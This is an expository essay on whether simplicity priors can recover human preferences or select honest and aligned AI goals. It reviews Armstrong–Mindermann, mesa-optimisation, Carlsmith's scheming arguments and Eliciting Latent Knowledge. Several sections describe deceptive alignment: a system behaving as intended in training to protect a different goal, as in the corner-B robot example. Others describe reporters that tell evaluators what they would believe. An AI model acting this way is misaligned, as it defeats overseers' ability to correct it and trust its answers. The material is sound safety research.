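New pictures could separate the rules in the photograph experiments, but in some problems no observation can. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer a person's goals from their behaviour, so that a machine can pursue those goals more effectively than the person does. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a method that doesn't account for these will interpret them as preferences.

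Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a preference for simple explanations could separate the two. They describe a person by three objects:

- A **policy** π gives the action the person takes in every possible situation. The machine is assumed to know it completely.
- A **reward function** R gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1, according to how much the person wants it.
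- A **planner** p turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's rationality and all of their biases.

A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. Without further assumptions, any reward function at all is compatible, because some planner turns it into the observed policy. Consider a smoker who wants to quit but lights a cigarette every evening. Four of the compatible pairs are:

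| Planner | Reward | What the smoker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sensibly but gives in to cravings | Good health, among other things | To quit |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the smoker does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what they do |
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the smoker does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what they do |

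The last three are degenerate, since they fit any behaviour and give no information about what the person wants. A complexity penalty need not exclude them, even though their planners and rewards seem to contain a long list of everything the person does. The list needs no more bits than the behaviour itself, and every compatible pair must contain enough information to produce that behaviour.

The proof takes the shortest compatible pair, whatever it is, and builds the degenerate ones from it. Suppose the shortest pair takes a million bits. A program can apply its planner to its reward, which yields the policy π. A few more instructions turn π into a degenerate pair. For the second row of the table, they define a reward that compares an action with the one π prescribes and returns 1 if they match, and a planner that searches for the action with the highest reward. If these instructions take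 100 bits, the degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100. In general,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(shortest compatible pair) + c

where c is the length of the added instructions. It is small in any language that can express such basic operations briefly, though one could invent a language in which it is large.

The same method reverses any reward. For a planner p, define the opposite planner −p as the one that treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

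(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The pair (−p, −R) therefore predicts exactly the same behaviour as (p, R), and its length differs by at most c. In the smoker's case, the negated pair describes a person who wants bad health but plans against that goal, and so usually looks after themselves.

Choosing the wrong reward function could lead to poor results. The regret of a course of action is how far it falls short of the best available one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that if nothing limits what the true reward might be, then for any course of action there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

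Changing the complexity measure doesn't remove the problem. A penalty on the reward alone favours the planner-reward pair whose reward is zero everywhere, and a penalty on the planner alone favours pairs whose planner picks the action with the highest or lowest reward. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the fixed planner, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann extend this result to the other two degenerate pairs if the planner can read the program that computes the reward.

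### Could the intended pair be the shortest?

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest, but not that the intended pair is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann call that claim a conjecture and give three informal arguments for it. The first is that human biases are intricate. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. The second is that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and between people, and a person may change their mind, so choosing one account seems to need information that behaviour doesn't contain. The third is that nobody has found a simple method of inferring preferences from behaviour, despite a very long search.

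In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, one reviewer criticised this step, objecting that the draft assumed the complexity of human biases without justification and gave no upper limit on its constants. The reviewer found the authors' response to the first objection convincing and raised the score.

A later published reply argues that Occam's razor may be sufficient. Perhaps the shortest program for a person's behaviour works by running the intended planner on the intended reward. The degenerate pairs would then contain that program plus a few extra instructions, making them slightly longer than the intended pair. The proof does not exclude this. The informal arguments show that the intended pair is complex, but a person's behaviour is complex too, and the arguments do not establish which takes more bits to describe.

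The reply also argues that if this reasoning discredits Occam's razor for inferring preferences, it should also discredit it for physics, where most scientists trust it. Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions. One could instead treat the whole history of the universe as the initial conditions, with laws that do nothing, or start with no initial conditions and use laws that specify every event. By the same construction, both alternatives are almost as short as the best theory.

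The comparison with physics holds only in part. Much of physics is prediction, which does not depend on how a theory divides laws from initial conditions. Predicting a person's behaviour does not depend on how the explanation is divided either. But a machine that acts on the person's behalf needs the division, because it must know which part to serve and which to correct. Physicists also need to separate laws from initial conditions when they ask what would have happened under other conditions.

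*Preferences and biases, the information argument* defends the theorem another way, by arguing that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information must come from somewhere else. This is not decisive either, because if the shortest program for the behaviour already contains the intended planner and reward, a few more bits may be enough to identify them. It is an open question whether the shortest program for human behaviour does contain them. The brain may have no separate planner and reward, in which case the program would probably not divide in the intended way.

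The conjecture is unproven, but this reply does little to defend the simplicity prior. The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair, so the intended pair can be at most c bits shorter than any of them. A 20-bit difference would make a simplicity prior favour the intended pair by about a million to one. But such a difference would depend on how briefly the chosen language expresses a few basic operations, and another reasonable language might reduce or reverse it. Further observation can't increase the difference, since all the pairs predict the same behaviour. With the biased coin, by contrast, each further toss adds on average to the evidence for the better model.

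Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions about what counts as rational or which rewards are likely, and that no amount of observed behaviour can supply them. People agree to some extent about one another's motives, so they must share such assumptions. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a machine that already understands human concepts might need only to be told to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true.

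Knowing how a person reached a decision may also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, whose hand loses only if her opponent Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The call is the same in both cases, but the calculations behind it use different information. If Alice were a program with clearly and accurately named variables, the code would show which calculation she had made, but brains have no such labels.

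## Simplicity arguments about AI systems' goals and honesty

A bird classifier that relies on the background has learned the wrong rule, but it has no goal. A planning system with a wrong rule could do more damage, because it might competently pursue the wrong goal in situations nobody tested. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that pressure towards short descriptions makes this more likely. They call their analysis speculative, and it rests on theory rather than experiments.

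### From short descriptions to stand-in goals

The argument has four premises:

1. Training favours models with short descriptions.
2. When a task needs complicated behaviour, a program that searches for good actions can be much shorter than a list of the actions.
3. Training judges such a program by its behaviour, whatever goal it searches for.
4. Many goals produce the same behaviour in training, and some are simpler than the intended one.

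If all four hold, training tends to produce a system that searches for ways to achieve a simple stand-in goal. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained model that runs its own search.

They support the first premise by citing explicit penalties, the simplicity bias of neural networks, and the limited size of a model, which forces it to use its parameters sparingly. These pressures exist, but none measures program length. Weight decay, the most common penalty, depends on the size of the weights.

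A maze illustrates the second premise. Suppose the way out takes 1,000 left or right turns with no pattern. Listing the turns takes 1,000 bits, while a general path-finding program might take 500. Selecting for the shortest program would then produce one that can solve any maze, even if the training data contained only one maze.

The third premise matters when different goals lead to the same behaviour in training. If every door in the training mazes is red, an agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward. They behave differently only when the doors are blue. More informative training does not always help. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward arrives when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward is for the lamp, but a system whose goal is to press the button behaves the same way, so training does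 not correct its goal.

The fourth premise is the least secure. Hubinger and colleagues expect several stand-in goals to be simpler than the intended one in most cases because there are so many of them, but the number of alternatives alone doesn't establish this. Only a few goals can have short descriptions, and many of the alternatives may be longer versions of the intended goal, such as "reach a door, except on Tuesdays". A better reason is that the intended goal may refer to something the system can't observe. Early humans could not perceive DNA, so a person whose goal was to spread their genes would have needed an inborn model of it. Goals about food and pain can be short because both relate directly to the senses. This reason is weaker for language models, whose training text describes human aims at length.

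Designers can add training situations in which the stand-in goals lead to different behaviour from the intended goal. If the intended goal takes 20 bits to specify, up to about a million goals could be shorter, and Hubinger and colleagues infer that ruling them all out gets exponentially harder as the intended goal becomes more complex. This may be too pessimistic, because if each added situation rules out half of the remaining goals, about 20 situations could be enough. Training still couldn't rule out goals that differ from the intended one only in situations it can't reproduce.

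### Systems that only appear aligned in training

The argument also extends to a system that behaves as intended during training only because this protects a different goal from being changed. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it:

- The goal covers what happens after future training updates.
- The system has a model of the training objective and of the fact that training selects for it.
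- The system expects this selection to end at some point.

In one example, training rewards a robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The robot runs five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training replaces its goal and it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three.

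A deceptive system may have a shorter description than one with the intended goal built in. The built-in goal has to be complete from the start, whereas a deceptive system can have any long-term goal and work out the training objective from its surroundings. But a system whose goal is to meet the training objective, whatever it is, can also work out the details from its surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues say that description length might favour either of these systems over one with a built-in goal, so it does not single out deception.

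A counting argument is meant to close this gap. In the version in *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a system with good intentions needs a fairly specific goal, whereas a deceptive one could aim to maximise almost anything over the long term, such as paperclips, staples or happiness. More of the systems that score well in training would therefore be deceptive, and training would probably select one of them.

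Carlsmith is moved by a loose version of this argument: if so many goals lead to deception, the possibility deserves serious weight. The strict version assumes that training is equally likely to produce each individual system, which he doubts. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a person who prefers Mexican food may still eat at the Mexican one. Training might easily overcome even a large imbalance. If there were 2^100 deceptive goals for each good one, and each training step could halve the remaining goals, 100 steps would offset the imbalance, and a large training run may have a million.

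### What counting would predict about ordinary networks

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the reasoning behind counting arguments also implies, falsely, that neural networks should fail on new data. Twenty new yes-or-no examples can be labelled in about a million ways, and only one is entirely correct. If every function that fits the training data were equally likely, a network would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, but trained networks often get all 20 right.

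The objection defeats a count that weights all functions equally, as the no-free-lunch theorem assumes, but it is less effective against a count that favours simpler functions. If each function has a weight of 2^(−length), functions that follow the pattern in the data outweigh those that add arbitrary exceptions, so the weighted count correctly predicts that networks generalise. A weighted count of goals could still favour stand-in goals, depending on how much shorter they are than the intended goals and whether training follows such weights.

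### How much a goal adds to the description

In a toy analysis that Carlsmith examines, Evan Hubinger divides the description of a planning system into three parts:

total = world model + search procedure + goal

The systems being compared differ only in their goals. Carlsmith estimates how much a model with a trillion parameters could save by leaving out a concept as complex as honesty. If at most 1% of its parameters represent such concepts, and it has at least 10,000 of them, each concept takes up at most a million parameters on average. Leaving one out would therefore save at most about a millionth of the model.

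Even this is probably an overestimate, because a deceptive system also needs the concept of honesty if its trainers reward honest behaviour. Once the system has the concept, making it the goal may require little more than a pointer to it. A 50-bit address can pick out any one of 2^50 concepts. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal would save at most 50 parameters out of a trillion. The saving could also be zero. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger and co-authors elsewhere consider "minimise next-token prediction error" about as simple as the simplest long-term goal.

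If one goal takes 50 fewer bits to describe than another, a prior of 2^(−length) would make it about 10^15 times as likely, however large the model is. But over a billion training tokens, 50 bits come to only 0.00000005 bits per token, so a very small difference in fit would outweigh them. The saving is decisive only if the systems fit the training data equally well and training follows the prior almost exactly.

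Two results give good reason to doubt that it does. Shaw and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on parity with description length as the objective, but it ended up with a description almost 3,000 times longer than a known solution. Teney and colleagues (2025) changed which functions a network learned easily by changing its activation function, so a function with a short program need not be simple for a network. In his own estimates, Carlsmith mostly counts the parameters a network uses for a goal instead of the length of a program. This avoids the arbitrary choice of a programming language, and parameters are a resource that training has to work with, though he offers no exact way to measure how many a goal uses.

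He also points out that if training selected the simplest long-term goal, the resulting system might have the goal of maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen never mattered in training. One can avoid this strange prediction by supposing that goals related to the training tasks are easier to adopt. But the intended goal is closely related to those tasks, so it would also be easier to adopt.

Strong selection for simplicity would also weaken a system's reason to be deceptive. A deceptive system behaves well so that training does not change its goal. If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones regardless of behaviour, behaving well does little to protect the goal.

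The three-part formula may be wrong because it treats the goal as a separate component that training can swap while everything else stays the same. Human values are mixed up with habits, tastes and skills, and Carlsmith suspects the same could be true of AI systems. Replacing a goal could then require changes throughout the network, and the extra reasoning needed for deception might require its own parameters.

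### Simplicity against extra reasoning

A deceptive system has to work out that good behaviour in training serves its goal, and keep checking that it still does. Carlsmith compares the computation this reasoning needs with the benefit of a simpler goal. He imagines a network that performs up to 10,000 sequential steps per input, and assumes that deciding to behave well takes at least ten of them.

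| | Share of the model's resources |
|---|---|
| Computation used for the extra reasoning | about 0.1% |
| Parameters saved by a simpler goal | at most 0.0001% |

The percentage of extra computation is 1,000 times the percentage saved, and Carlsmith concludes that the extra computation probably matters more. However, the two percentages refer to different resources, and the calculation doesn't show how much either one improves performance. The first figure also applies only if the system repeats the reasoning for every input. If it does the ten steps once and then writes 1,000 tokens, the steps take up only 0.0001% of the computation. If training stores the conclusion in the weights instead, it adds to the description length rather than the computation.

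Hubinger and colleagues also expect deception to need more computation, but they suggest that the extra amount could be small compared with what a difficult task requires. Carlsmith accepts that both effects could be negligible compared with other influences on training, such as how early developers stop it. His comparison is a reason to doubt that simplicity favours deception overall, but it is weak evidence that training will prevent deception.

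### A reporter for what a predictor knows

A similar problem arises when people want honest answers from a model that knows more than they do. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, takes a camera's video and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The predicted video may look fine even if the diamond is gone. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

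People train the reporter on cases that are simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would get all of these right:

- A **direct translator** finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and expresses it in human terms.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

They disagree only when the video would mislead a person, which is when an honest answer is most useful.

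Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the problem precise with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs in which arrows show what affects what, with separate nodes for chance events, decisions and rewards. In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the developers can't observe it, so the graph has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The system's answer y to a question about Y is honest if its own model makes y the most probable value:

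P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every alternative y′

The paper proves two theorems about systems that adapt optimally to every change in their environment. If evaluators make mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every such system gives the answers the evaluators would believe. If the evaluators are always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives the answers they would believe, provided that the training process does not favour some systems over others that perform equally well.

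A complexity penalty removes this indifference, so the second theorem does not rule out a penalty that selects the translator, but it doesn't show that one exists either. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, but the translator's length depends on how much the two descriptions differ.

Predictable mistakes in the training labels make it harder for a complexity penalty to favour the translator over the simulator. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong in a way the simulator reproduces. With λ = 1, changing the translator's answers to match these labels takes about 8,100 bits, so the translator's description would have to be more than 8,100 bits shorter than the simulator's. With ten times as many labels, the required difference would be ten times as large.

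### The length of each reporter

At first sight, a complexity penalty should favour the translator. The simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a method of reasoning with it. The translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor:

translator's length ≈ number of concepts × bits needed to find each one

simulator's length ≈ bits for a person's model of the world and way of reasoning

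The translator's length depends on the predictor, unlike the simulator's. As an invented example, suppose a person's model takes 10 million bits and the questions involve 1,000 concepts.

| Bits needed to find one concept | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 10 million |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 10 million |

In the last row, the penalty selects the simulator. Both reporters fit the training answers perfectly, so a larger λ would not change the result.

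Christiano and colleagues explain why a large predictor might be hard to translate. If the predictor represents a room as solid objects, counting the people in the room is fairly easy. If it uses molecules, atoms or fields, each additional level can make the definition of a person longer. They see no obvious limit to that length, although they admit that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity.

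Training a separate reporter for each type of question would help, because a translator that answers only questions about diamonds needs very few concepts, while a simulator may still need most of the person's model. With one concept and the figures above, the translator remains shorter than the simulator until finding that concept takes 10 million bits. This raises the predictor size at which the penalty fails, but a sufficiently complex predictor could still exceed it.

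The comparison may also overstate the simulator's length. A predictor trained on human writing already contains a lot of information about what people believe, so a simulator that reuses it can be much shorter. The translator could benefit in the same way if the predictor already uses human concepts. Which reporter is shorter then depends on how easily each can locate the information it needs in the predictor, as with pointers to goals.

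The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss proposals to train another model to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it, as far as possible while keeping enough to answer a large set of questions. These proposals face a related difficulty, because the shortest code may be one based on human beliefs. Such a code gives short codewords to the answers a person would find likely after seeing the video and leaves out everything else the predictor represents. It reproduces the person's errors, yet it can be shorter than any code that would help with translation.

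But finding the code could take an enormous amount of computation. For 100 yes-or-no questions there are 2^100, or about 10^30, possible sets of answers, and the simplest method would check them all. There may be approximations that need less computation. The Alignment Research Center expects the best practical compressor to use something like translation for some information and human beliefs for the rest.

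### Penalties on computation

Penalising the reporter's running time looks more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to compute what a person would conclude from the video, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already computed.

A large predictor makes the translator slower as well as longer. If the predictor has 10^13 variables and an answer depends on many of them, reading them all may take more time than simulating a person. But the simulator's running time may also grow, because perfect reasoning about a realistic world is infeasible and the simulator may have to keep computing to improve its answers. The translator reuses reasoning that the predictor has already done, and the time this saves may grow as predictors get larger.

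This advantage affects training only if the training questions are hard enough. If the simulator can answer them all correctly with a modest, fixed amount of reasoning, then the translator again needs more computation than the simulator once the predictor is large enough. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because neither reporter may be able to answer them. For example, if the video shows an encrypted message, neither may be able to say what it means. Useful questions are ones that the predictor has solved and that the simulator could solve only with a lot of computation. People must also know the answers, which is a difficulty because the answers they know are usually ones they can work out themselves. Evidence that becomes available later might reveal the answers to some suitable questions. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a dataset could contain enough of them.

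Another version of the penalty also counts the computation needed to produce each part of the predictor's state that the reporter reads. The predictor may compute where the diamond is before it computes the final picture, so a translator could stop earlier than a simulator. Sometimes the order is reversed. If a power cut freezes the picture, the predictor can immediately compute that a person will go on believing the diamond is there, but may take much longer to compute whether it is. The penalty would then favour reporting the person's belief.

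Hubinger and colleagues call a time penalty "a double-edged sword". It discourages deception, which takes extra reasoning, and internal search in general, since fixed rules usually run faster. But if a system does search, the penalty can favour a stand-in goal that is quicker to apply than the intended one. For example, a child whose only goal was to pass on their genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces their chance of having children twenty years later, while a child who simply dislikes pain avoids the injury without this calculation.

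A penalty on computation time may also reduce a model's abilities. Carlsmith considers it fairly easy to put models under time pressure or limit their computation, but notes that strict limits begin to resemble using less capable models. Hubinger is pessimistic because developers keep building larger models, which have more computation available and so more room for algorithms that are short but slow. He adds that choosing the smallest network that fits the data, one way to favour speed, leads to the peak of the double-descent curve, where error on new data is high. Rohin Shah replies that current models don't fit their training data completely, so this comparison may not apply to them. If Carlsmith is right that the extra computation deception requires far outweighs the description length it saves, a mild time penalty might be enough to discourage it. The strength of the penalty makes no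 difference to the choice between the two reporters, because they fit the training answers equally well and even the mildest penalty selects the faster one.
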